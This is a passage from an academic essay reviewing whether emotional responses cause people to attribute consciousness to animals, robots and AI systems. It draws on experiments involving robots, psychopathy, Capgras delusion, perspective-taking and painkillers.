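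Gough also replies that his self-recording thermometer meets the higher-order requirement, and he finds it highly implausible that it is conscious when cats and dogs are not. Carruthers could discount this intuition as he does others of its kind, because people may deny that a thermometer has experiences only because nothing about it prompts them to imagine being one. He could add that a log of temperatures is the wrong kind of second-order representation. But if he discards every intuition about which things are conscious, he has to work out the right kind by studying humans alone, which is the method Gough criticizes.

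### Being moved without attributing a mental state

Carruthers's sympathizer still has to know something about the animal's state of mind. Monsó argues in *Empathy and Morality in Behaviour Readers* that a creature can respond to another's distress for moral reasons without attributing any mental state.

Monsó borrows the idea of a *behaviour reader* from sceptics about animal minds, chiefly Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues. A behaviour reader can classify what others do and predict what they will do next, but has no idea of anything unobservable behind the behaviour. If such a chimpanzee saw another with pursed lips and bristling hair, it would recognize a threat display and expect a charge, without thinking that the other chimpanzee was angry. Monsó assumes for the sake of argument that animals are like this, to show that even a behaviour reader could have a kind of empathy.

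Her example is a dog called Higgins, whose owner, Jane, is crying on the couch. Higgins comes over nervously, rests his head on her lap and licks her arm. Monsó sets four conditions for what she calls *minimal moral empathy*:

1. Higgins can detect distress behaviour, here from Jane's tears, posture and smell.
2. A reliable mechanism makes him distressed, and his distress is directed at her behaviour. Preston and de Waal's perception-action mechanism is one candidate.
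3. His distress includes an urge to change the situation.
4. His feeling and his action are appropriate only if Jane's distress really is bad, although he cannot have that thought himself.

The last condition makes the emotion moral, because it allows Higgins to be morally mistaken. Monsó says that if Jane were sad only because she was watching the end of *Titanic*, her distress would not be bad and Higgins's reaction would be misguided.

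One objection is that Higgins only wants to get rid of something unpleasant. The primatologist Frans de Waal raised the same doubt about the monkeys that gave up food when getting it meant shocking a companion, and called the possible motive "avoidance of aversive vicarious arousal". Monsó replies that the unpleasantness may be the form that Higgins's concern takes. He could escape the sight of Jane by leaving the room, but he goes to her. The reply is fair in principle, but a dog might also approach because crying owners have petted it before.

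If Monsó is right, a creature can be moved by another's distress, and try to relieve it, without judging that anyone feels anything. So a strong emotional response in people may also not involve a judgement about consciousness. Her argument does not show that people can make the judgement without emotion. It also leaves open whether Higgins attributes consciousness in the looser sense of treating Jane as someone who feels. He comforts her much as a person would, and Winch might say that he has an attitude towards a soul. Higgins lacks only the opinion that she has a soul, and Wittgenstein thought people did not need that opinion either.

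### Cues that trigger attribution

Adam Arico, Brian Fiala, Robert Goldberg and Shaun Nichols proposed in 2011 that a few simple cues lead people to attribute experiences. Sytsma describes their *agency model* in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*. On this model, a fast, automatic process classifies something as an agent if it has a face, moves in certain distinctive ways or seems to interact with its surroundings. People are then inclined to attribute many mental states to it, including pain. A slower, more deliberate process can overrule this inclination, as when someone reminds herself that a cartoon has no feelings.

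No step in this process requires emotion. When the dog yelps and pulls back its paw, the friend across the room classifies it as an agent, if she has not already, and takes it to be in pain. Her distress can come afterwards, as a response to the pain she has attributed to the dog. This order fits both the ordinary idea that people are upset *because* an animal is suffering and the definition of affective empathy.

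To test the model, Arico and his colleagues showed people pictures of insects, plants, vehicles and moving natural objects, and asked them to decide as fast as they could whether each kind of thing could feel pain, happiness or anger. They reasoned that if a picture inclines people to say yes, those who say no will need extra time to overcome that inclination. Björnsson and Shepherd (2020) summarize the results in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*. People attributed these feelings to insects more often than to the other things. They were also slower to deny them to insects than to vehicles or moving natural objects, as the model predicts. But they were slow to deny them to plants as well, even though plants have no face and do not chase anything. Perhaps being alive is itself a cue, or perhaps people hesitated because they were unsure what to say about living things.

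### An experiment to separate cue and emotion

The experiment measured only the speed and content of people's answers, so it cannot rule out that emotion influenced those answers. A picture of an insect may well produce a twinge of disgust or pity that a picture of a lorry does not. On either account, someone who sees a dog being kicked will usually feel distress and attribute pain to it, so finding both responses does not show which came first.

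A better experiment would vary the cues and the emotion separately. Participants could watch an unfamiliar machine being struck. For half of them, the machine would have eyes and turn towards whoever struck it. For the other half, it would have no eyes and would not turn. Some participants in each half would first undergo a procedure that dulled their emotional responses without affecting their attention or eyesight. Everyone would then say, within a second or so, whether the machine felt pain. If the cues work without emotion, they should increase attributions of pain as much in the participants with dulled emotions as in the others. If the cues work by arousing emotion, they should have much less effect on the participants with dulled emotions.

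A suitable procedure is hard to find, because one that makes people feel less may also make them notice less. Researchers could check for this by asking participants whether the machine *saw* the person who struck it, since dulled emotion should not affect their answer. Timing alone would not show whether the judgement depends on emotion. Sweating takes a second or more to begin, so a very quick attribution of pain would come before it, but the emotional activity in the brain that caused the sweating could have started before the attribution.

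Both accounts may be partly right. Jack and Robbins (2012), in *The Phenomenal Stance Revisited*, report that attributing experience to a creature increases moral concern for it, and that moral concern increases attributions of experience. Robbins and Jack could also say that the cues trigger the minimal attribution that comes before feeling. The disagreement would then be about what it is to attribute consciousness, which an experiment on causes could not resolve.

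### The robot that sees but does not hurt

Experiments that Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery published in 2010 are awkward for the agency model. People without training in philosophy were asked about Jimmy, a simple wheeled robot with a video camera and two grasping arms. They tended to agree that Jimmy saw red when he moved a red box, but to deny that he felt pain when a box gave him an electric shock. If Jimmy has enough cues to count as an agent, the agency model implies that people should have been inclined to attribute both experiences to him.

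Fiala, Arico and Nichols answered that the participants had time to think, and so applied to Jimmy what everyone in their culture has heard: that robots have no feelings. This belief should also make people reluctant to say that he sees. To test this, the philosophers let participants choose as many descriptions of the scene as they liked, including "detected green" and "saw green". Seven of 25 people said that Jimmy saw green, compared with 16 of 28 who said it of a human doing the same task.

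Sytsma found the human figures odd, because barely half of the participants agreed that an ordinary person who picked out the green box had seen or detected green. He suspected the wording, since the other options mentioned a green *box*. When he repeated the study with small changes, 42% said that Jimmy saw blue, and when he changed the option to "saw the blue box", slightly more than half chose it. Björnsson and Shepherd call the results ambiguous, but the results do suggest that many people are willing to say that a robot sees, even when other descriptions are available. Sytsma also remarks that people commonly believe that robots lack pain and emotion, which is no reason to deny that they see.

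This need not refute the agency model, because the model describes a quick inclination and the people judging Jimmy were not in a hurry. But its defenders then need to show that people who deny that Jimmy feels pain are overcoming an inclination to say the opposite. They could support this by finding that people deny Jimmy's pain less often under time pressure.

Björnsson and Shepherd's experiments show that explicit attributions of consciousness can depend heavily on information with no obvious emotional appeal. Participants read about a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a person, in stories that involved no suffering and showed no face. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the machine probably has a conscious mental life. The average rating was 2.54 when the description said that the same inputs would always produce the same behaviour, and 4.17 when it said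 that they could produce different behaviour. The difference was similar when the question mentioned only seeing colours and feeling emotions, not making decisions. Whether scientists could predict and control the machine made no significant difference. However, the researchers did not measure emotion, and readers may have found it harder to feel for a machine whose behaviour was fixed by its inputs.

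### Whether people have a concept of consciousness

Philosophers count seeing red and feeling pain as clear examples of phenomenal consciousness, and the philosophers whom Sytsma and Machery tested denied both to the robot Jimmy. Other people should have done the same if they had the same concept. They did not, and Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not think of experience in this way. If so, someone who decides that a robot or a fish can feel pain may not be applying any general idea of consciousness.

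Earlier evidence had seemed to suggest the opposite. In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural various sentences about a company sounded, from 1 (weird) to 7 (natural). "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" scored 5.3, while "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" scored 1.9. Knobe and Prinz inferred that people distinguish being upset from feeling upset, and think that companies cannot feel. In *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Sytsma and Machery objected that companies also cannot do what upset or joyful people do, such as cry or laugh. They showed that people find it just as weird to say that Acme is eating a burrito (1.2), though eating has nothing to do with consciousness. They argued that an experiment can reveal a concept of consciousness only if it compares things that behave and function alike, as Jimmy and his human counterpart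 do when they perform the same task with the same boxes.

Bryce Huebner described a human or a robot with either a human brain or a computer processor, and asked people whether it had beliefs and whether it felt pain. Their willingness to attribute beliefs did not differ significantly across the four cases, but they attributed pain far more readily to the human with a human brain than to any of the others. Of those asked about the human with a processor, 11 agreed that he felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 were undecided. Huebner found a broadly similar pattern for happiness. He concluded that people ordinarily link pain with emotion, and that the philosophical category of phenomenal consciousness obscures this link.

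Sytsma and Machery first explained their results similarly, suggesting that people distinguish states that are pleasant or unpleasant from states that are neither. Sytsma later came to think that people regard colours as features of objects and pains as features of bodies. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, describes evidence for the claim about pains. When people read about a badly injured soldier who notices nothing until the battle is over, 70.2% say he had a pain during the fighting but did not feel it. If pain is something in damaged flesh, a metal robot cannot have it, whatever its inner life is like.

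Reuter adds that English has no everyday word for phenomenal consciousness. About 13,000 of the 21,011 uses of "consciousness" in a large collection of American texts come from academic articles and science blogs, and in many others the word just means being awake. In a database of tens of thousands of conversations with children and adolescents, "hurt" appears 4,348 times. Reuter found only one use of a word like "conscious", by a nine-year-old reading aloud about a sick rabbit.

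But people can have a concept without having a word for it, and the Jimmy results have a simpler explanation. Chalmers suggests that words like "see" have two meanings, one for picking up information and one for having an experience. People could say that Jimmy sees red in the first sense while denying that he experiences it. "Pain" suggests the experience more strongly, perhaps because pain matters more morally, as Gough proposes. Sytsma and a colleague found in 2019 that people would also say that the robot was "experiencing red", but this is weaker evidence against Chalmers's explanation than it seems, because people don't ordinarily use "experience" in its philosophical sense either.

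The methods may also be too weak to support either conclusion. In *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, Wyrwa (2022) argued that comparing one or two states cannot show whether people group *all* conscious states together. Researchers would have to include sounds, smells, mental images, thoughts, moods and nonconscious mental states, and see whether people sort them as philosophers do. He thought the question should remain open until they did.

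### The affective stance

By 2025 Wyrwa was more willing to use these experiments. In his critique of the phenomenal stance, he argues that the stance depends on ordinary people recognizing that experiences are phenomenal, and that the evidence suggests they have no concept of this. The best reply is probably his own earlier argument that such studies do not settle the matter. Robbins and Jack can also reply that taking the stance doesn't require a general concept. A child who winces at her brother's grazed knee may be responding to him as a subject of experience long before she could say what seeing red and feeling pain have in common.

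His objection that the theory confuses experience with emotion is harder to answer. Some conscious states, such as seeing blue, are not emotional, and some emotions may not be conscious, as when a man is angry with his brother for weeks without realizing it. If so, attributing emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for attributing consciousness. The Jimmy experiments add to the problem, because if people do credit a robot with visual experience while feeling nothing for it, they attribute consciousness without taking the phenomenal stance.

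Wyrwa also tested the link with moral concern. According to the theory, the more conscious states people attribute to a being, the more they should care about its welfare. But he found that attributing some conscious states to a being made people see it as less of a moral patient. Attributing conscious states also affected how far people saw the being as a moral agent, someone who can do right or wrong. This may explain the drop, since people tend to see others as either doers or victims, and a being that seems more capable may also seem less vulnerable. But agency does not always reduce concern. Sytsma and Machery, as described by Theriault and Young, argue that both agency and experience contribute to moral standing.

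Wyrwa concludes that moral concern depends on attributing affective states (affects, emotions and moods), which he calls the *affective stance*. This explains why people worry about a robot that seems frightened but not about one that only sees colours. In an unpublished study by Huebner and Prinz, people judged switching off an android without its permission to be about equally permissible whether it could feel pain (3.10 on a scale where 7 meant forbidden) or emotions (3.21). This result would be expected if pain and emotions both count as affective, but the study included no android without feelings for comparison.

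Wyrwa's affective stance resembles Robbins and Jack's phenomenal stance, since both mainly concern states that feel good or bad. But Wyrwa's abstract definition requires only that an observer attribute such states, while Robbins and Jack's also requires her to feel something. A calm vet who attributes pain and fear to a dog therefore takes the affective stance even if her pulse never changes. On this view, the emotions central to moral concern are the ones people attribute to others, whether or not they feel any themselves.

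### Replacing reactions with indicators

The most practical way to keep emotion out is to decide in advance what would count as evidence of consciousness and then look for it. Researchers have done this for fish by testing whether they will put up with something unpleasant to get a painkiller. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, offer a much more general procedure, designed for AI systems but also applied to humans, flies and thermostats. They worry that people are disposed to see a mind in anything that seems to act with purpose, because failing to notice a real agent was once more dangerous than imagining one. They think mistakes in either direction could be serious, since people might give burdensome protections to machines that feel nothing or mistreat vast numbers of machines that suffer.

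Their procedure sets aside the question of what consciousness ultimately is, and asks what kind of organization goes with it. Theories disagree about this, so Chandaria and colleagues sort them by the level of description that each treats as critical:

- what the system does (behavioural);
- how it processes information (computational);
- how its parts physically affect one another (intrinsic causal-structural);
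- how it works as an organism (organismic);
- how it is coupled to its surroundings (organism-environment).

Each level has its own indicators, which an assessor uses to estimate how likely the system is to have what consciousness would require at that level. She also estimates how likely each level is to be the critical one. She then averages the first set of estimates, weighted by the second, to get her overall estimate.

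Suppose, in a simplified example with two levels, that an assessor thinks there is a 40% chance that information processing is what matters for consciousness and a 60% chance that being organized like an organism is. She finds it 70% likely that a certain machine has the right information processing, and 5% likely that it has the right organismic features. Her estimate that it is conscious is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.31. A colleague who reads the evidence the same way, but gives information processing only a 10% chance of being what matters, gets 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.115. They can see that they agree about the machine's features and disagree about theories of consciousness, which is much more than they would have learned if one had said that the machine seemed conscious and the other that it did not.

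The full model also accounts for how the levels depend on one another. Systems with the same fine-grained organization must behave alike, though similar behaviour can come from very different organization. Evidence about fine-grained organization therefore counts for more than evidence about behaviour. The cues that most easily move people, such as a face, a cry or a startled movement, count for less because they are all external.

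For current large language models, estimates of the probability of consciousness ran from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how the assessor read the evidence and which theories she favoured. Chandaria and colleagues warn that these figures show how much the result depends on its assumptions, and are not a measured range for that probability. The procedure makes people state their assumptions and lets others check how new evidence changes an estimate, even if it may seem little better than intuition because it can give almost any answer.

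### Whether empathy returns in the choice of indicators

Someone still has to choose the indicators, and empathy could influence the choice. Gough thinks it should, because researchers need moral judgement to decide which similarities to humans count. But some indicators come from theories of consciousness, and many of those theories grew out of experiments that compared what people report experiencing with what happens in their brains. The experimenters had to accept that their volunteers were conscious, perhaps because they had always responded to other people as conscious. They did not have to feel anything for a volunteer who reported seeing a flash.

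Empathy may also lead a researcher to an indicator of consciousness without being the reason to accept it. A biologist who feels sorry for an injured octopus might wonder whether it would seek out a place where it had once been given a painkiller. Her pity explains why she thought of the test, but the test's quality depends on what kinds of state could produce the behaviour. A colleague who feels no pity for the octopus can judge that as well as she can.

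Ordinary intuition plays a larger part in checking the method. Chandaria and colleagues tested whether their model gives sensible results for a human and a thermostat. Each assessor has her own case as evidence that humans are conscious, but nothing comparable for the thermostat. Carruthers might ask how she knows that the thermostat feels nothing, and whether she is sure only because she cannot imagine being one. She can answer that most scientific theories agree with her. The theories do not agree in this way about a fly or a language model, and there is no obvious answer to check the method against.

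Emotion is most likely to return through the numbers assessors assign. An assessor who has grown fond of a system may read an ambiguous indicator generously, or become more confident in theories on which the system is conscious. She could do this in good faith, and her written calculation would look as careful as anyone else's. Researchers could test for this by giving all assessors the same technical description and having some of them spend a week with the system first. If that group gave higher estimates, the week would have affected the result, and they would have to say what they had learned that was not in the description.

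## Whether emotional responses cause people to attribute consciousness

Even if assessors thought a machine was more likely to be conscious after spending a week with it, fondness might not be the cause, because they could have grown fond of it after they began to think it had feelings. To find out whether emotion causes people to attribute consciousness, researchers need cases in which a person's emotions change and little else does. Some illnesses come close to this, and experimenters have tried to create such cases with stories, instructions and painkillers.

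### What each view predicts

The views differ over what should happen to people's judgements when their emotions change.

| View | Emotion removed | Emotion reduced | Emotion increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion causes attribution | People stop attributing experience, at least in doubtful cases | They attribute it less often or less confidently | They attribute it more, even to machines |
| Robbins and Jack: emotion is part of fully regarding something as conscious | People attribute experience only by rote, with little concern | Concern weakens | Concern grows, and so do attributions of experience |
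| Arico and colleagues: simple cues trigger attribution | No change, if people still notice the cues | No change | No change |
| Carruthers: imagination produces attribution | No change, if people can still imagine being the animal | No change | No change, unless they also imagine more |

Gough's moral option makes no prediction here, because it concerns which beings merit empathy and not which ones receive it.

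Evidence about other humans is a weak test of the first view, because an adult who lost all emotion would still remember that people feel pain. Emotion is more likely to affect judgments about fish or robots, because many people have no settled belief about whether these are conscious. Robbins and Jack's view is also hard to test, because someone who ticks "it is in pain" on a questionnaire may be doing so by rote. Researchers have to check whether people's concern for the being varies with their answer.

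### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy show little empathy or guilt. In 1997 James Blair and his colleagues showed slides to 18 psychopathic offenders and 18 other offenders while recording their skin conductance. The psychopathic offenders responded less than the others to slides of people in distress, but the two groups responded about equally to threatening slides, and also to neutral ones. Two studies from the 1970s had also found that psychopathic people respond less to signs of another's distress, though a 1970 study had not. Blair reviewed this and similar work in *Responding to the emotions of others* (2005).

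Psychopathic people seem to understand other minds well enough. Three of the four studies that Blair reviewed found that they do as well as other people on tests of inferring what others think and intend, and the fourth used an unusual measure. Psychopathic adults can usually tell when a face is sad, though most studies find they have trouble recognizing fear. According to Dolan (2025), in *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind-reading ability. One result was particularly surprising*, adults who reported more callousness did better than others on a test of understanding people's thoughts and intentions.

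A person whose palms do not sweat when they see someone weeping can still say that she is sad. This is good evidence that adults do not need arousal to attribute a feeling to another human, but weaker evidence about how they learned to do so. Children with psychopathic tendencies, unlike most adults with psychopathy, are worse than their peers at recognizing sad faces. Perhaps an emotional response helps a child learn what a sad face means, and children who lack that response learn it later in other ways.

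Some later studies make it less certain that people with psychopathy have reduced arousal. *An examination of autonomic and facial responses to prototypical facial emotion expressions* found no relation between scores on the standard clinical checklist for psychopathy and skin conductance responses to emotional faces. But the participants as a whole responded no more to emotional faces than to neutral ones, so there was hardly any emotional response for psychopathy to reduce. *Diagnosing callous-unemotional personality traits by heart rate orienting responses* found that the heart slowed more for pictures of distress than for neutral pictures in people with few callous traits, but not in more callous participants, who also said the pictures affected them less.

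A child who sweats little when someone cries might also sweat little in response to other things, so a low response may have little to do with other people. *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task* describes a test of 1,082 children aged nine and ten, who waited for a burst of unpleasant noise. Children with smaller skin conductance responses tended to be rated bolder by their parents, but not meaner.

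### Autism and the contrast with psychopathy

Robbins and Jack proposed autism as a condition with the opposite pattern to psychopathy. Many studies have found that autistic people often have difficulty working out what others believe. Yet in a 1999 experiment by Blair, autistic children, like other children, had larger skin conductance responses to pictures of distressed people than to neutral pictures. If psychopathy dulls the emotional response but not the understanding of beliefs, and autism does the reverse, the two capacities must depend on at least partly different mechanisms.

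This contrast has held up better for psychopathy than for autism. Blair claimed only that the evidence for an emotional deficit in autism was weak. Many studies had reported that autistic children are poor at recognizing expressions, but the difference usually disappeared when researchers compared them with children of the same verbal mental age. Theriault and Young point out that autistic people vary too much for a sharp contrast, and that some have difficulty recognizing basic emotions in faces. They suggest that other conditions, including bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder, may fit the pattern as well or better.

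Researchers disagree about whether autistic people respond more or less strongly to others' emotions than most people do. In *Psychophysiological indicators of empathy, social interaction, and attention in children with autism* (1999), only the typically developing children's hearts slowed significantly when they heard a cry, which suggests a weaker response in autism. Smith argues that autistic people feel others' emotions more strongly than most. He cites adults with Asperger syndrome who report high distress at others' suffering, and children who sometimes refuse to look at pictures of distressed people. Such a child could seem indifferent to someone judging by behaviour alone.

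Whatever the truth about autism, these studies mostly tested whether people can identify a belief or name an expression, and did not measure how much capacity for experience people attribute to others.

### The agency and experience dimensions

The usual way to measure whether people attribute consciousness to others comes from Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). In online surveys, people compared pairs of characters, including a baby, a robot, a dead person, an adult and God, on mental capacities such as the ability to feel pain. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many ratings, and found that two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation.

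*Experience* accounted for 88% of the variance in ratings and covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. *Agency* accounted for another 8% and covers self-control, morality, memory, recognizing emotions, planning, communication and thought. People were more reluctant to harm characters they rated high in experience, and more inclined to punish harmful characters they rated high in agency.

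Experience in this sense differs somewhat from phenomenal consciousness. It includes personality, which is not an experience, and most of its other items are feelings or drives. The list does not include seeing red, so the scale cannot identify someone who thinks that a robot sees but feels nothing. Because people compared characters with each other, the scale also measures only how much capacity they thought one character had relative to another. They might have rated a fish below a dog and still thought the fish was fully able to feel pain.

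### Mind perception in psychopathy and autism

In 2011 Gray, Jenkins, Heberlein and Wegner repeated the survey and also gave the participants, who were not patients, questionnaires about autistic, psychopathic and schizotypal traits. Schizotypal traits resemble symptoms of schizophrenia but are milder. According to the summary in *Differential patterns in mind perception in subclinical paranoia* (2021), people with more psychopathic traits attributed less experience to humans and animals, those with more autistic traits attributed less agency to adults, and those with more schizotypal traits attributed more agency and more experience to things such as trees and the dead.

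The psychopathy result is what one would expect if emotion helps cause people to attribute experience, and it extends to animals, where emotion can have more influence. But the study measured traits with questionnaires and did not measure anyone's emotional response to the characters. Attributions might also affect emotion, since someone who thinks that animals feel little has less reason to be upset about them. A callous person may also find it convenient to believe that his victims feel little. The schizotypy result shows that attributions can rise for reasons that may be unrelated to empathy.

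Attempts to repeat the 2011 study have had mixed success. *The Relationships Between Mind Perception and Personality Traits* (Tharp and Holtzman, 2015) tested 180 people online and reported that the 2011 results "were not entirely replicated". *Mind Perception and Individual Differences* (Tharp, Holtzman and Eadeh, 2017) also had 180 participants, but described its results as consistent with the 2011 study. In both versions, ordinary personality traits predicted mind perception about as well as the clinical traits, or better. In the earlier version, disagreeable people attributed less mind to living and nonliving things alike. Callous people may therefore give low ratings because they attribute less mind to everything, rather than because they fail to respond to suffering.

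### Capgras delusion

A person with the Capgras delusion believes that an identical or nearly identical impostor has replaced someone, usually a partner or relative. The delusion is relevant here because the usual explanation involves a loss of arousal. Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young began from *prosopagnosia*, the inability to recognize faces. Some people with prosopagnosia still have larger skin conductance responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* explains how Ellis and Young reversed this pattern to account for the Capgras delusion. A man with the delusion recognizes his wife's face but lacks the usual emotional response, so she looks right but feels like a stranger. Later tests confirmed that patients lacked the usual skin conductance response to familiar faces. Most theorists think that patients also fail to reject the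 far-fetched idea that an impostor has replaced the familiar person.

People with Capgras delusion seem to lack the usual arousal at the sight of a familiar face, and most seem to conclude that the person is someone else. If this arousal were what led people to attribute a mind, they should conclude instead that the person no longer has one. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2019) reports 34 cases from the records of a London mental health service. In 14 of them (41%), the patient thought that the impostor had malicious intentions, and so still attributed a mind to the impostor. Six patients had been verbally hostile to the supposed impostor, and two complained that the impostor's emotional responses differed from the real person's.

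However, perceived malice is evidence that a patient attributes agency, and weaker evidence that he attributes experience. Currell and colleagues' criteria also covered the belief that a robot had replaced someone, and a patient who believes this of his wife may think that the replacement feels nothing. Their results do not separate such patients from those who believe in a human double.

The arousal missing in Capgras syndrome also seems to be the wrong kind for testing whether emotional responses lead people to attribute consciousness. According to *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome*, healthy people respond more to the faces of those they love than to other known faces, and more to famous faces than to unfamiliar ones. This response appears to track how familiar or important someone is, and people don't think strangers are less conscious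 than celebrities. *Capgras delusion for animals and inanimate objects in Parkinson's Disease* also cites cases in which the delusion was about objects, which never had a mind.

The theory does not fully explain even the delusion. Seven of the 34 patients misidentified people outside the family, including one who misidentified "the population of Great Britain", and a missing sense of familiarity cannot explain why someone thinks that strangers have changed. The cases do suggest that a person can lose one automatic emotional response to a face and still treat its owner as a person. A more direct test would be to show a patient the woman he believes is an impostor in pain, and record both his skin conductance and whether he thinks she is suffering.

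### Whether moral concern raises attributions of experience

Clinical conditions change many things at once, so experiments on healthy people are better for finding causes. Jack and Robbins (2012) ran four studies to test whether attributing a mind to a creature affects moral concern for it, and whether moral concern affects the mind people attribute. In the first two, they varied the description of a creature's mental capacities and measured participants' moral concern for it. Concern depended mainly on whether the creature was described as having experience, such as feelings and conscious awareness, and much less on agency, such as thoughts and free will. In the other two, they varied moral concern and measured the mental capacities participants attributed to the creature. Greater concern led people to attribute more of a mind to it, and the effect was stronger for experience than for agency.

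Only the last two studies bear on whether emotion causes people to attribute consciousness, and they provide evidence that moral concern does. But moral concern need not involve much emotion, as the example of the calm vet shows. People might also reason from concern to experience. Someone who learns that the law protects octopuses from cruelty could sensibly infer that octopuses can probably suffer, without feeling anything for them. To show that emotion causes the attribution, researchers would have to find that the effect weakens when people feel less emotion.

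### Harming a robot

In 2015 someone beheaded hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, in a Philadelphia park, and many people expressed sympathy for it online. Psychologists call one possible explanation the *harm-made mind*. According to the theory behind it, people think of any moral wrong as having a wrongdoer and a victim who suffers. If they see a deliberate wrong with no obvious victim, they attribute a capacity for pain to its target. In the original experiments, reading about intentional harm made people more willing to attribute pain to a robot, a patient in a persistent vegetative state and even a corpse.

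Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated the robot version with 429 people and then with 677. Participants read about George, a complex social robot. Some read that he could detect and show emotions, while others read that he had no emotional abilities. In the story, his caretaker either re-oiled his circuits or stabbed his sensors with a scalpel. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that George could feel pain.

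Harm raised the ratings only slightly. In the larger experiment, the average for the emotional George rose from 2.14 to 2.73, and for the unemotional George from 1.34 to 1.57. Harm accounted for about 1% of the variation in the first experiment and 2% in the second, while the description of George's emotional abilities accounted for 8% and 14%. Every average was well below the midpoint of 4. Harm mostly made people disagree less strongly that George felt pain, and rarely led them to believe that he did.

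Harm had no overall effect on ratings of the rest of George's mind. Wieringa and colleagues split this result into an indirect effect through pain ratings and a remaining direct effect. People who attributed more pain to George also attributed more of a mind to him, which made the indirect effect positive (0.20 of a point in the larger experiment). The direct effect was negative (−0.21), so the two nearly cancelled out. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people also "dehumanize" a harmed robot, perhaps to justify what happened to it. A simpler explanation could be that harm raises only the pain rating, while pain and mind ratings go together for other reasons. In that case, this method would always produce a negative direct effect.

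The researchers changed a story but did not measure how readers felt. Participants plainly disapproved of Dr Richardson, but the theory requires only that they recognize a wrong and infer a victim. Arico and his colleagues could attribute the result to a cue added by the story, while a defender of emotion could attribute it to the pity the story arouses. The result is therefore evidence that moral context influences the attribution of pain, but not evidence about whether it does so through emotion.

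### Asking people to imagine being a pig

In the first experiment of *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) had 271 Americans read about a farmed pig that lived in a crowded shed until its slaughter. They told one group to imagine how the pig felt and to feel the full impact of what it had been through, told another to stay objective and detached, and gave a third no instructions. They measured empathic concern, which is how compassionate, sympathetic and tender the readers felt. It averaged 4.71 out of 7 in the imagining group, 4.35 in the group without instructions and 4.03 in the objective group.

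But moral concern for farmed pigs averaged 5.12, 4.72 and 4.93 in the same order, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, 273 people read about an "emulation", a software copy of a human brain that worked in a factory until its owners shut it down as obsolete. Imagining its feelings again produced more empathic concern than staying objective did, but again made no difference overall to moral concern, which averaged 3.95 in the imagining group and 4.04 in the objective group.

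Ladak and colleagues did find an indirect effect of imagining on moral concern. Imagining raised empathic concern, and people with more empathic concern also had more moral concern. The estimated indirect effect was small (standardized coefficients of 0.09 for pigs and 0.07 for emulations). Their supplement, *Extending perspective taking to nonhuman animals and AI*, reports that the result for emulations held after controlling for how much participants cared about things in general. They suggest that staying objective raised moral concern in some other way that cancelled out this effect. That is possible, but random assignment supports only the first link, from imagining to empathic concern. People who already cared about pigs may have felt more compassion as they read, in which case the compassion did not produce their moral concern.

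These experiments provide little evidence about how people attribute consciousness. The articles told everyone that the pig and the emulation suffered psychologically, so participants did not need to work out whether either one felt anything. In the pig experiment, the instructions also did not change personal distress, so they affected something closer to compassion than to the friend's flinch. Researchers could adapt these experiments to test Carruthers's view by asking people to imagine being an animal whose consciousness is in doubt, and then asking them whether it feels anything.

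### Painkillers and other people's pain

Theriault and Young describe a common way of studying how the brain's responses to one's own pain overlap with its responses to another person's. A coloured light signals that either the participant or her partner is about to get a painful shock. Parts of the participant's anterior insula and cingulate cortex respond in both cases, even though she cannot see, hear or touch her partner. She must attribute feeling to her partner before she can respond this way, because the light signals her partner's pain only if she already believes that it means a shock is coming to someone who can feel it.

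Some researchers have altered one process to see whether the other changes, because an overlap on a scan does not show that one affects the other. In 2015 Markus Rütgen, Claus Lamm and their colleagues gave some of 102 participants a placebo pill described as a powerful painkiller. It reduced both the pain they felt from electric shocks and their empathy for another person who received shocks. In a second experiment, with 50 people, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids undid both effects.

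In 2016, Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way tested the effect of a real painkiller on empathy. In two experiments, with 80 and 114 students, some took acetaminophen (paracetamol) and others a placebo, and neither the students nor the experimenters knew who had taken which. The students read about misfortunes, such as a knife cut down to the bone, or imagined another participant hearing painful blasts of noise. Those who had taken the drug rated other people's pain as less severe and felt less distress about it. They also found the noise less unpleasant themselves, and this difference statistically accounted for the drug's effect on their empathy.

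These are the best experiments so far in which researchers dulled the observer's response and left the evidence about the other person unchanged. They show that the response affects how *much* pain people judge others to be in. A student who lowers her rating of a knife wound still thinks it hurts. Similarly, the patients who had never felt pain gave accident victims low ratings but did not conclude that they felt nothing.

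The painkiller may not work through emotion. A student who has just found a blast of noise bearable has a reason to think that others will too. She would be judging their experience by her own, as simulation theory says people do, and would lower her estimate of their discomfort even if she felt no sympathy to begin with. The finding that the effect was mediated by how unpleasant the student found her own noise fits this explanation rather well.

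### The missing experiment

Some causal claims have reasonable support. People care more about a creature when they learn that it can feel. When they care more, or read that someone has deliberately hurt it, they attribute somewhat more feeling to it. Taking a painkiller lowers people's estimates of how much pain other humans are in. Emotion seems unnecessary for attributing feelings to other people, because psychopathic adults do so with little arousal. Nobody has yet shown that dulling people's emotions makes them stop attributing feeling to a being whose consciousness is in doubt.

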